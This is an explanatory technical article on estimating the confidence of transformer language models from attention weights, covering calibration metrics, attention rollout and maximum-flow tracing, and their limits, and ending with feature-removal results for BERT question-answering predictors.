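# Estimating the confidence of transformer language models from attention flow

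## What attention weights and confidence scores are

A language model writes text one piece at a time by computing a probability for every possible next piece, picking one, and repeating. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer's wrong answers read as fluently as its right ones, so people who rely on them want a confidence score, a number that is higher when the answer is more likely to be correct. One possible source is the model's attention weights, which measure how strongly each piece of text draws on the others while the model computes its answer. Researchers follow these weights through the model, reduce them to a few numbers, and check whether the numbers differ between right and wrong answers.

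### From tokens to hidden states

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the word DEEPSEEK, which becomes the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. The model looks up a learned vector, or list of numbers, for each token and combines it with information about the token's position. Each vector had 512 numbers in the 2017 transformer. Each has 12,288 in the largest GPT-3 model (Chedid, 2026, *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*).

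The vectors then go through a stack of layers, each of which updates every token's vector. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state. In each layer, attention first moves information between tokens. A feed-forward network then updates each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a learned matrix, applies a simple non-linear function (the 2017 model set negative numbers to zero), and multiplies the result by another learned matrix. The word "France" in a question can therefore affect the vector from which the model computes "Paris" only through attention. This is the basic reason to expect attention weights to carry any information about an answer.

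A residual connection adds the output of each step to its input vector, so $x$ becomes $x + f(x)$, and normalization keeps the numbers in a stable range. A token therefore carries its earlier content forward even where it gives itself no attention weight, and the raw weights do not show this carryover.

### The attention formula

To compute attention, the model multiplies each hidden state by three learned matrices and gets three shorter vectors: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The query of token $i$ and the key of token $j$ together determine how much $i$ draws on $j$. The value of $j$ is what $i$ receives. In symbols,

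$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_r \exp(q_i \cdot k_r / \sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad z_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j .$$

The dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$ is large when the query and the key point in similar directions. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in each vector, stops the scores from growing with $d_k$. The softmax function then takes the exponential of each score, which makes it positive, and divides by the sum of the exponentials, so that the results sum to one. Vaswani and colleagues wrote the whole operation as $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^\top/\sqrt{d_k})\,V$, where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices.

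The attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is the share of token $i$'s update that comes from token $j$, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. Row $i$ of the attention matrix lists these weights for every token that token $i$ can draw on. If token $i$ has scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three tokens, its weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and its update is 0.67 times the first value vector plus 0.24 times the second plus 0.09 times the third. Each row must sum to one, but a column can sum to much more than one if many tokens draw heavily on the same source.

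A layer runs several of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own learned matrices and its own attention matrix. The 2017 transformer had eight heads per layer, and the largest GPT-3 has 96. The model joins the heads' outputs and multiplies them by another learned matrix to produce a vector of the original length. Using "the attention" of a model therefore requires choosing among many matrices or averaging them. Above the first layer, the hidden state at each position already mixes in content from other positions, so a large weight on position 5 in layer 20 does not necessarily mean that the layer receives much information from the original token 5. Attention rollout and maximum attention flow are two ways to trace these mixtures back to the input.

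### Encoder models and generative models

The original transformer had an encoder, which processed the sentence to translate, and a decoder, which wrote the translation. In the encoder, every position could draw on every other position. In the decoder, a mask set the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, so the softmax gave them a weight of exactly zero.

The mask exists because the decoder's task is to predict the next token. The full text is available during training, so without the mask the model would copy the next token instead of predicting it. When the model generates text, the later tokens do not exist yet.

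Later models often kept only the encoder or only the decoder. BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) is an encoder that uses context on both the left and the right in all its layers. It suits tasks where the whole text is available from the start, such as marking the answer to a question in a given passage. The generative models behind chatbots keep the decoder's masked, left-to-right attention.

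In an encoder, the question's tokens can draw on the passage and the passage's tokens on the question. In a generative model, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so studying how the answer used the question means looking at the answer's rows. Later rows also cover more tokens. The tenth token spreads its weight over at most ten tokens, and the thousandth over as many as a thousand. For this reason alone, a measure of spread such as entropy can rise along a text, whether or not the model is going wrong.

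### Why a wrong answer can have a high probability

The final layer of a generative model gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. Longer answers tend to have lower probabilities, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead, $\bar{p} = (p_1 p_2 \cdots p_T)^{1/T}$ for an answer of $T$ tokens.

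But this is the probability that certain words follow others, and it can be higher or lower than the probability that the answer is correct. It can be too low because the probability is divided among different wordings of the same answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris".

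A confidence score based on token probabilities can be too high because each token's probability depends on the preceding text, including any mistakes in it. Once a model has made a mistake in its working, it may assign a high probability to the wrong result that follows. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) measured this on mathematical word problems in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, got 35% of the problems in the GSMHard collection right, and the average probability of its final-answer tokens differed from the actual share of correct answers by about 0.62. If the scores were too high throughout, they averaged about 0.97. Averaging over all the tokens, including the working, reduced the error to 0.46, and using the geometric mean reduced it to 0.32, which is still poor.

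Post-training, which turns the pretrained base model into an assistant, adds to the problem. In pretraining, a model learns to assign high probability to real text, and Kalai and colleagues show why this favours well-calibrated probabilities. If the model consistently gave too much probability to one class of statements, lowering those probabilities would improve its training score, so training tends to remove the error. Post-training has other goals. Kalai and colleagues also note that most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing always gives a better expected score than abstaining. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and much less so afterwards.

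Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, counted confident errors in five pairs of models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, each pair a base model and its post-trained version. On 22,267 factual questions, the base models each gave between 38 and 104 wrong answers with a probability of 0.95 or more, while the post-trained versions each gave between 560 and 2,061. Confident right answers also became more common, so it is fairer to compare the share of confident answers that were right. By their counts for Mistral-7B, that share fell from 96% to 75%. The chat format accounts for some of the increase in confident errors, but when both versions of three models were given the same bare prompts without it, the post-trained ones still made 4 to 14 times as many.

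Models can give wrong answers with high certainty even when they have the right knowledge. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) documents many such answers to questions for which the model demonstrably had that knowledge. The confidence score also depends on the text before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each answer fixed and measured its probability after different text. The average was 0.15 after a bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which was above the models' accuracy in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. Changing the text also changed how the answers ranked by probability.

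All this makes a second estimate of correctness attractive. One option is to ask the model again, but 68% of the confident errors in the post-trained models that Huang and colleagues studied were stable, meaning that the model repeated the same false answer when sampled ten more times. Another option is to use the model's internal states. Researchers can apply a fixed formula to attention weights, which gives a training-free score, or fit a small model to answers already labelled right or wrong, which gives a correctness predictor. However, the internal states may not reveal errors. When Huang and colleagues translated Mistral-7B's hidden states into provisional next tokens, layer by layer, confident right and confident wrong answers developed in much the same way. That analysis did not examine attention weights, so it does not settle whether they can reveal errors.

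### Ranking and calibration

A confidence score can be good in two separate ways. It can rank answers well, meaning that right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. It can also be well calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 70% of the answers scored 0.7 are right.

In an example set of ten answers, five have a confidence score of 0.9, and four of those are right. The other five have a score of 0.6, and two of those are right.

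| Score | Right | Share right | Gap | Gap after halving the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 of 5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| 0.6 | 2 of 5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence score. It takes the gap between the average score and the fraction of correct answers in each bin, then averages these gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. Here the ECE is 0.15. The result depends somewhat on the choice of bins, a weakness that *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models* (Geng, Cai and colleagues, 2023) points out.

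AUROC measures ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance level. For example, six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. If the right answer scores higher in 12 pairs and ties in 10, the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71.

Halving every score leaves the answers in the same order, so AUROC stays at 0.71, but the calibration error rises to 0.225. If all ten answers instead get a score of 0.6, the share that are correct, calibration is perfect but AUROC drops to 0.5. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* that good calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for deciding which answers to accept.

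Poor calibration is also easier to fix than poor ranking, given some labelled answers. Ma and colleagues used isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never reverses the order of two scores, and reduced the calibration error on GSMHard from 0.62 to 0.06. However, a curve fitted on GSMHard made the same model's calibration worse on GSM8K, an easier collection. The curve also added no information about which answers were wrong. Attention weights are therefore most useful if they improve the ranking.

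Two other common measures of ranking in this research are the risk-coverage curve and the area under it, AURC. The curve plots the error rate among the answers kept (the risk) against the share of answers kept (the coverage), adding answers from the highest score to the lowest. In the example, keeping the top half gives an error rate of 20%, and keeping everything gives 40%. AURC is the average error rate over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. It also depends on the model's overall accuracy, and one very confident mistake raises the error rate at nearly every point on the curve. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) shows a case in which AURC improves even though AUROC and accuracy both get worse.

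The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) compares the gain from discarding the lowest-scoring answers first with the gain from a perfect ordering, both relative to discarding at random:

$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{score}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{perfect}} - A_{\text{random}}},$$

where each $A$ is the area under a curve of answer quality against the share discarded. A value of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value means that the score tends to be higher for wrong answers. Under the definition in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020), the ten answers have a ratio of 5/12, or about 0.42. Some newer work, including *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025), stops the calculation once half the answers are gone, because few applications could afford to discard more, and its values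 are not directly comparable with those for the full curve. Unlike AUROC, the ratio also works when quality comes in degrees, as it does for translations and summaries.

### Predicting errors and explaining answers

Researchers study whether attention weights predict that an answer is wrong and whether they explain how the model arrived at it. These two questions are easy to confuse.

Attention weights can predict errors without causing them, as long as the two are reliably associated. Suppose that attention spreads more widely when a question is vague, and that models get vague questions wrong more often. The spread would then predict errors, even if narrowing it would not correct any answers. The test of a confidence score is whether it ranks correct new answers above incorrect ones.

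To be faithful, an explanation must name what actually influenced the output, not just tell a plausible story about it. Vaswani and colleagues suggested in 2017 that attention might make models easier to interpret, and researchers have disputed this since. The formula gives grounds for caution. Chedid notes that moving an amount $\delta$ of weight from one token to another changes the result of the attention step by $\delta(v_1 - v_2)$, where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the two tokens' value vectors. If the vectors are equal, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give the same result as the reverse. Even when the result does change, later layers may not use the difference. To find out whether a weight mattered, one has to alter something and see whether the answer changes.

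A correctness predictor with an AUROC of 0.95 could therefore rely entirely on patterns that had no part in producing the answers. Attention weights could also identify exactly which sentence of a passage a model used without helping to catch an error, because the model may have used the right sentence but produced a wrong answer from it.

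## How attention is traced through the layers

*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) introduced attention rollout and maximum attention flow, now the two standard ways to trace attention back to the input. Abnar and Zuidema meant these methods as tools for visualizing and debugging a model. Both need only the attention weights and give one number per input token.

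### Why upper-layer weights say little about the input

Hidden states above the first layer mix content from many tokens. Abnar and Zuidema observed how this affects attention weights in a small model they trained to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the verb must agree with "key", not "cabinets". The model had six layers with eight heads each and was right 96% of the time.

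The model's attention patterns differed clearly between positions only in the first couple of layers. In the upper layers, the weights were almost uniform. Abnar and Zuidema explain that the upper hidden states have absorbed so much context that they may all carry similar information. It then makes little difference which of them the model draws on, so the weights have to be traced back to the input to measure how much each word matters.

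### Adding the residual connection

Following the weights down means accounting for the residual connection, which adds each token's old vector to its update. Let $V_l$ hold the hidden states at layer $l$ and let $W$ be the layer's attention matrix, averaged over its heads. Ignoring the learned matrices that turn hidden states into value vectors, the attention step is

$$V_{l+1} = V_l + W V_l = (W + I)\,V_l ,$$

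where $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each row of $W$ sums to 1, so each row of $W + I$ sums to 2. Halving everything gives rows that sum to 1 again:

$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I .$$

In the adjusted matrix $A$, every token keeps at least half of its own content at every layer. The even split is a simplification that would be accurate if the attention update and the old vector were always the same size.

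### Two tokens, two layers

For example, a generative model with two layers might read a text of two tokens. The first token can attend only to itself, so its row is (1, 0) in both layers. The second token has raw weights of (0.6, 0.4) in layer one and (0.2, 0.8) in layer two. After the adjustment, these become (0.3, 0.7) and (0.1, 0.9).

Rollout multiplies the adjusted matrices, from the top layer down to the first:

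$$R = A_2 A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.37 & 0.63 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The 0.37 is the sum of two paths from the first token to the second token's position in the top layer. The direct path contributes 0.1. The other path goes through the second token's position one layer down, where the first token's share is 0.3. The top position takes 0.9 from there, so this path contributes 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. In general, rollout multiplies the weights along each path and adds the products for all paths between two points. The resulting shares for each position sum to 1.

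Without the residual adjustment, multiplying the raw matrices would give (0.68, 0.32) and make the first token look like the main source. Using only the raw top-layer weights, (0.2, 0.8), would instead overstate the second token's contribution.

Maximum attention flow treats the same adjusted weights as pipe capacities. It calculates how much fluid could run from the top of the second token to a given input token if no pipe carried more than its capacity and nothing leaked at the joints. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. The first token can receive 0.1 through its own position and 0.3 through the second token's position, for a total of 0.4. Only one path reaches the second token, with pipes of 0.9 and 0.7, so the maximum is 0.7. Larger networks need a maximum-flow algorithm because paths share pipes, so the paths' capacities cannot simply be added.

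The two values sum to 1.1 because each is calculated separately, with the whole network available. Each is at least as large as the corresponding rollout share, because it is the maximum possible flow and rollout is itself a possible flow. Suppose one unit of fluid enters at the top and splits at every position in the proportions of that position's row. No position holds more than one unit, so no pipe exceeds its capacity, and the amount that reaches each token is exactly its rollout share.

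Rollout and maximum flow differ more in deeper models. If the second token's attention row is (0.1, 0.9) in all 32 layers of a stack, rollout assigns $0.9^{32}$, or about 0.03, to the second token itself and the remaining 0.97 to the first token. Maximum flow gives 1.0 for the first token and 0.9 for the second. In a deep model, rollout tends to concentrate on a few tokens, while maximum flow tends to be high for many.

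Maximum flow also takes far more computation than rollout. According to Abnar and Zuidema, for $n$ tokens and $d$ layers, computation grows as $dn^2$ for rollout and $d^2n^4$ for maximum flow, so doubling the length of the text multiplies the work by 4 for rollout and by 16 for maximum flow. With 32 layers and 1,000 tokens, the expressions come to about 30 million for rollout and a million billion for maximum flow. In *Generalized Attention Flow*, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) timed both methods on a ten-word sentence. Rollout took 0.15 seconds and maximum flow took 2.3 seconds. Newer maximum flow algorithms take time almost proportional to the number of pipes, which is roughly $dn^2$, but Azarkhalili and Libbrecht still consider the computation significant for long inputs.

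### Turning the trace into features

A correctness predictor needs a few numbers that mean the same thing for every answer, and a list with one entry per token does not meet that need. Researchers can summarize the list $r_1, \dots, r_n$ for the position that produces the answer in several ways:

- The entropy, $-\sum_j r_j \log r_j$, measures how widely the shares spread. For (0.37, 0.63) it is 0.95 bits, close to the maximum of 1 bit for two tokens. The maximum is $\log n$, so dividing by it makes texts of different lengths easier to compare.
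- The largest share, 0.63 in the example, measures how far a single token dominates.
- The share on the question adds up $r_j$ over the question's tokens. If the first token were the question, it would be 0.37. The same sum works for a passage or for the model's own earlier output.

All three work directly on rollout, but maximum flows must first be divided by their total, which turns (0.4, 0.7) into (0.36, 0.64). The flow to a group of tokens can be calculated in two ways. Adding the separate flows to the two tokens gives 1.1, while a single calculation for both gives 1.0, because the pipes leaving the top can carry only 1.0 in total. The question's share of the flow therefore depends on the method used.

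None of these numbers is guaranteed to indicate whether an answer is correct. An answer that draws little on the question might be wrong for that reason, or it might be correct because it draws on a passage that contains everything needed. Predictors that use such features have to learn how they relate to correctness from labelled answers, while training-free scores are built on an assumption about that relation.

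These features can also behave very differently from attention statistics taken from single matrices. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of recent open and closed language models, found that rollout shares at most 5.4% of its variance with either the mean or the maximum attention a token receives. Evidence that one kind of feature predicts errors is therefore not evidence that the other does.

### How well the traces match a token's influence

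Abnar and Zuidema tested their methods against blank-out, which replaces one input token at a time with a marker for an unknown word and measures how much the probability of the correct class changes. For 2,000 test sentences from the verb task, they computed the rank correlation between these changes and the attention from the position that feeds the classifier.

| Layer | Raw attention | Rollout | Maximum flow |
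|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| 3 | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| 4 | −0.09 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

In the final layer, tracing raises the correlation from 0.29 to about 0.7. But the simplest alternative to tracing, raw attention in the first layer, does about as well on this task, with a correlation of 0.69. The correlations vary a lot between sentences, with standard deviations of 0.39 for raw attention in the final layer, 0.24 for rollout and 0.22 for flow.

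A second measure of influence is the input gradient, which is how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in a token's vector. Final-layer correlations with the gradient were 0.46 for raw attention, 0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for flow. Most of flow's advantage over raw attention disappeared on a more ordinary model, DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT trained to detect sentiment. On 100 movie-review sentences, its final-layer correlations were 0.09, 0.13 and 0.14, in the same order. The verb task suits the method unusually well because one noun determines the answer.

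Abnar and Zuidema also looked at a few sentences, including one the model misclassified. In that sentence, both rollout and flow gave a high score to a plural noun that was not the verb's subject, which fits the wrong prediction. But in a correctly classified sentence, "the article on NNP large systems" (where NNP stands for a name), both methods gave high scores to the distracting noun "systems" as well as the subject. Two sentences are too few to tell whether this pattern separates errors from correct answers, but they show that it can appear in both.

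### Early tokens in generative models

Abnar and Zuidema tested both measures only on encoders, which have no mask. They warned that in a generative model the measures would be biased toward the first tokens of the text, and recommended normalizing for the number of positions each token can attend to.

The two-token example shows why. The first token's row is always (1, 0), so any share that reaches its position stays there, while every other position loses some of its share to earlier ones. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that without residual connections, and with bounded weights, the product of the attention matrices converges to putting all its weight on the first token as the number of layers grows, for every position and regardless of the text's content. Limiting each token to a window of recent tokens slows the convergence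 but does not prevent it.

Adding half of the identity matrix does not prevent it either. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, showed that any fixed mixture of attention and identity leads to the same limit. They replaced the fixed half with a weight $\lambda$ measured at each layer, so that the adjusted matrix is $(1-\lambda)I + \lambda W$, with

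$$\lambda = \frac{\lVert X_{\text{out}} \rVert + \lVert U \rVert - \lVert X_{\text{in}} \rVert}{2\,\lVert X_{\text{out}} \rVert} .$$

Here $X_{\text{in}}$ and $X_{\text{out}}$ are the hidden states before and after the attention step, $U$ is the update that attention adds, and the bars denote overall size. $\lambda$ is 0 when the update is zero and one half when the update is as large as $X_{\text{in}}$. Abnar and Zuidema assumed the second case throughout.

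Herasimchyk and colleagues compared the resulting profiles with the measured influence of each position on the next token, in ten models and three text collections. They calculated how far the weight in a profile would have to move, on average, to match the measured influence, as a fraction of the text's length. This distance was 0.62 without residual connections, 0.60 with the fixed half used in standard rollout, and 0.09 with the measured $\lambda$.

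This repair corrects only the average profile of positions, and a correctness predictor needs more than that. For five of the ten models, Herasimchyk and colleagues removed all content from the attention scores, leaving only the mask and a fixed penalty for distance. The resulting matrices are identical for every text of the same length, yet they still matched the measured influence closely. Much of what rollout picks up in a generative model is therefore position, which is the same for right and wrong answers. A predictor has to use what remains after the average profile is subtracted, and their results do not show how accurate that remainder is.

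Plots of ordinary rollout suggest that it may retain little information that distinguishes one input from another. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) plots rollout for two texts in three encoders and three generative models, including Qwen2-1.5B and Llama-3.2-3B. The paper reports that the weight concentrated on a few unimportant tokens and that different sentences were hard to tell apart. A trained predictor could still detect differences too small to see in a plot, but the entropy or largest weight of such a distribution would mostly describe those few tokens.

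*Attention Flows for General Transformers* (Metzger, Siber and colleagues, 2022) works out the maximum-flow network for generative models and for encoder-decoder models. Pipes run only between positions that the mask connects, and the flow ends at the position that predicts the next token. Metzger and colleagues also rescale the results, aiming to give every token the same score if every pipe had the same capacity. When GPT-2 continued the sentence "My name is John, my profession is", flow shifted strongly towards "profession" as the model produced the word "doctor". But the first token contributed the most, whatever the input, both in GPT-2 and in a related dialogue model. To save time on longer texts, Metzger and colleagues suggest skipping or averaging layers and merging the fragments of a word into one node.

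### The Shapley-value claim

*Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) appeared to give maximum flow a theoretical justification by arguing that it divides credit among tokens in a provably fair way. The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, divides a payoff among cooperating players by averaging what each player adds on joining, over every order in which they could join. For a given payoff, the division is unique, the parts sum to the whole, and a player who never adds anything gets zero. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky treated the tokens of one layer as players and the total flow through them as the payoff. Their proof assumes that blocking one token leaves the flow through the others in that layer unchanged.

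Metzger and colleagues pointed out that this premise is false, because tokens in the same layer can compete for a pipe elsewhere in the network. In the two-token example, the first token alone can receive 0.4 and the second alone 0.7, but together they can receive only 1.0 because both depend on the same pipe of capacity 0.9. The first token adds 0.4 if it joins first and 0.3 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 0.35, and the second token's is 0.65. These values differ from the separate maximum flows of 0.4 and 0.7.

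Azarkhalili and Libbrecht found a second problem. When a single calculation covers the whole network, the total flow is fixed, but its division among the tokens may not be. In the example, (0.3, 0.7) and (0.4, 0.6) are both maximum flows, as is any division in between. They set up the network in two equivalent ways and got different divisions for every sentence they tried. A Shapley value is unique, so these divisions cannot be Shapley values. This problem does not affect Abnar and Zuidema's original measure, which calculates the maximum flow to each token separately, because the size of a maximum flow is always unique.

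Their remedy adds a penalty that grows without limit as the flow in any pipe approaches zero or the pipe's full capacity:

$$-\mu \sum_e \big[\log f_e + \log(u_e - f_e)\big],$$

where $f_e$ is the flow in pipe $e$, $u_e$ is its capacity and $\mu$ is a small positive number. With the penalty there is exactly one best flow. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht then prove that its parts are Shapley values, but they do so by fixing the flow once and defining the payoff of a group as the sum of its members' parts. Metzger and colleagues had already used a similar definition, with separately calculated flows, and called the result trivial. Any list of numbers is a set of Shapley values for a game in which the payoffs simply add up. By that standard rollout shares qualify too, although Ethayarajh and Jurafsky had argued that they could not. The label therefore gives no reason to think that flow identifies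 the tokens that influenced an answer.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also remarked that total flow reflects the model's confidence, not whether its prediction is correct. But when the flow starts from a single position, the total cannot reflect confidence either, because it is 1 for every text. The weights leaving that position sum to 1, and the full unit can always reach the input, as it does in rollout. Any information about confidence therefore has to come from how the flow divides.

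### Adding gradients to the capacities

The more practical contribution of *Generalized Attention Flow* is a change to how the capacities are calculated. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht multiply each attention weight by its gradient, which measures how much the model's output would change if that weight changed slightly. They then set negative products to zero and average over the heads. As a result, a large attention weight gets a small capacity if the output does not depend on it.

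The methods were tested on BERT classifiers by masking the highest-scoring 10%, 20%, and so on up to 90% of tokens and recording the average drop in the predicted label's probability. A larger drop means the method found more influential tokens.

| Dataset | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow, weights only | Flow, weights × gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (movie-review sentences) | 0.348 | 0.322 | 0.371 | 0.427 |
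| IMDB (movie reviews) | 0.329 | 0.354 | 0.313 | 0.498 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 0.383 | 0.260 | 0.398 | 0.429 |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 0.353 | 0.304 | 0.388 | 0.439 |
| AG News (news topics) | 0.301 | 0.249 | 0.352 | 0.398 |

Rollout did worse than raw attention on four of the five datasets, which reverses the ranking from the verb task. Flow with plain weights beat raw attention on four of the five, by small margins. Adding gradients improved flow on every dataset, though on Yelp another method, which passes credit backwards from the output, scored higher, at 0.443. Gradients require a backward pass through the model, which adds computation to the confidence estimate. Much of the improvement in the best version of attention flow also comes from information that the attention weights do not contain. All the models in this test were encoders that classify text, so the table doesn't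 show how the method would do on generated answers.

### What the trace leaves out

Both methods use only the attention weights and ignore the value vectors that the weights multiply. A token with a weight of 0.9 and a value vector close to zero contributes almost nothing to the update, yet rollout attributes most of the update to it. Herasimchyk and colleagues accounted for this in the other five of their ten models by building effective weights from the attention weights, the value vectors and the matrices that combine the heads' outputs.

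The trace also leaves out the feed-forward networks, which can amplify or erase the information that attention has brought in. Metzger and colleagues name this omission as the main limitation of their approach. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave out these networks too, along with normalization.

Averaging the heads hides disagreement among them. If one head puts all its weight on token 1 and another puts all its weight on token 2, the average is (0.5, 0.5), the same as if both heads had spread their weight evenly. The average has maximum entropy in both cases, even though each head in the first case is focused on a single token. As a partial remedy, Abnar and Zuidema describe keeping a single head in the layer of interest and averaging the heads only in the layers below.

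The average can miss an influential token, as an example from Metzger and colleagues shows. A sentiment model rated "John is a good killer" as negative with a probability of 0.89. Adding a smiling emoji changed the rating to positive, with a probability of 0.59. The averaged flow still ranked "killer" as the most important word, although some individual heads sent a flow of 1.0 to the emoji.

Because of these omissions, a trace describes where information could travel but doesn't measure its effect on the output. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) makes the same distinction between internal routing and influence on the prediction. In the models that *Surrogate Fidelity* covers, rollout patterns were very similar across models (median shared variance of 86%) but almost unrelated to the effects of removing parts of the input (shared variance of 2% or less).

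*Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation* (Tang, Rönchen and colleagues, 2021), an early attempt to use maximum flow on actual errors, ran into this gap. It studied translations between English and Chinese in which the model had dropped a negation, including one where a sentence that began "unhappily" came out as "fortunately". If the model made these errors because the negation never reached the decoder, the flow from the decoder back to the negation word should have been lower than in correct translations. From English to Chinese it was practically the same, at 0.77 for correct translations and 0.78 for dropped negations in the sixth decoder layer. From Chinese to English it was 0.82 for correct translations and 0.72 for dropped negations. Across the layers tested, the correlation with the outcome was between 0.04 and 0.15 for flow and at most 0.23 for raw attention.

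Tang and colleagues concluded that analysing attention flow holds little promise for detecting such errors. Dropped negations were rare, which limits how high the correlation can be, so the gap of 0.10 for Chinese to English may be more informative than the correlation of 0.15 suggests. But most flows in both groups were high, as expected from a measure of the maximum that could get through. The decoder had access to the negation even when it omitted it.

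## Feature-removal experiments on reading-comprehension models

Between 2020 and 2023, researchers trained small predictors to detect when BERT-type models had answered a question wrongly, and some included attention weights among the predictors' inputs. This work contributed much to the idea of estimating confidence from attention, but the models are now old. They do extractive question answering, which means they select part of a given passage as the answer and cannot write their own. The results are mainly of historical interest and provide little evidence about how current generative models behave.

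### Deciding when not to answer

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) designed the experiment that later studies adapted. They trained BERT on SQuAD, a collection of questions that crowdworkers wrote about Wikipedia articles. They tested it on a mixture of half new SQuAD questions and half questions from a collection the model had never seen, such as TriviaQA (trivia questions) or NewsQA (questions about news articles). The obvious confidence score is the probability that the model gives its chosen answer. By this score, many wrong answers to the unfamiliar questions ranked above right answers to SQuAD questions, because the model was overconfident on the unfamiliar ones.

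Their remedy was a correctness predictor, which they called a calibrator. It was a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees, with seven inputs, none of them taken from attention: the passage length, the answer length and the five highest answer probabilities. They trained it on questions from SQuAD and one other collection, and tested it on a mixture of SQuAD and a third collection. The five collections besides SQuAD give 20 such pairs of training and test collections. On average across these pairs, the predictor reduced the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC, here in percent) from 20.54 to 18.47, and raised the share of questions the system could answer while staying 80% accurate from 48% to 56%.

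### The weakest link between question and passage

In *Know When To Abstain*, a 2020 Stanford student project mentored by Jia, Xie and Wang added attention to this design. They suspected that a model tends to answer wrongly when it neglects part of the question. If a question asks for the second president of a country and no word in the passage attends to "second", the model may well select the first president's name.

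For a single attention head, their feature is

$$f = \min_{i \in Q}\; \max_{j \in C}\; \alpha_{ji},$$

where $Q$ is the set of question tokens, $C$ is the set of passage tokens and $\alpha_{ji}$ is passage token $j$'s attention weight on question token $i$. The maximum finds the strongest link from the passage to each question token, and the minimum picks the weakest of these links. If a question has three tokens and their strongest links are 0.30, 0.22 and 0.04, the feature is 0.04.

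Xie and Wang computed it for each of the 12 heads in BERT's first layer. Their predictor's other eight inputs were the lengths of the question and the answer, the five highest answer probabilities and the variance of those five. The predictor used XGBoost, which builds decision trees in sequence, each reducing the errors left by the earlier ones. For each of the 20 pairs, they trained the predictor on 2,000 SQuAD questions and 2,000 from one other collection, and tested it on 8,000 questions.

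The predictor ranked answers better than the answer probability did in all 20 pairs. On average, AURC fell from 20.25 to 18.23, and coverage at 90% accuracy rose from 22% to 31%. A perfect ranking would have had an AURC of about 9.6, so the predictor achieved about a fifth of the possible improvement in AURC. Xie and Wang also added the 2,000 extra questions to BERT's own training data. The retrained model's answer probability had an AURC of 19.85, so the extra questions were more useful for training the predictor.

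### Removing one group of features at a time

To find out which inputs mattered, Xie and Wang left some of them out and measured the performance again.

| Features left out | AURC (lower is better) | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.23 | 57.73% | 30.83% |
| Question length | 18.35 | 57.32% | 30.64% |
| Answer length | 18.24 | 57.68% | 30.83% |
| Variance of the top five probabilities | 18.25 | 57.65% | 30.88% |
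| Top five probabilities | 18.63 | 56.17% | 28.74% |
| All 12 attention features | 19.68 | 53.80% | 24.84% |
| Top five probabilities and their variance | 24.46 | 34.43% | 6.8% |

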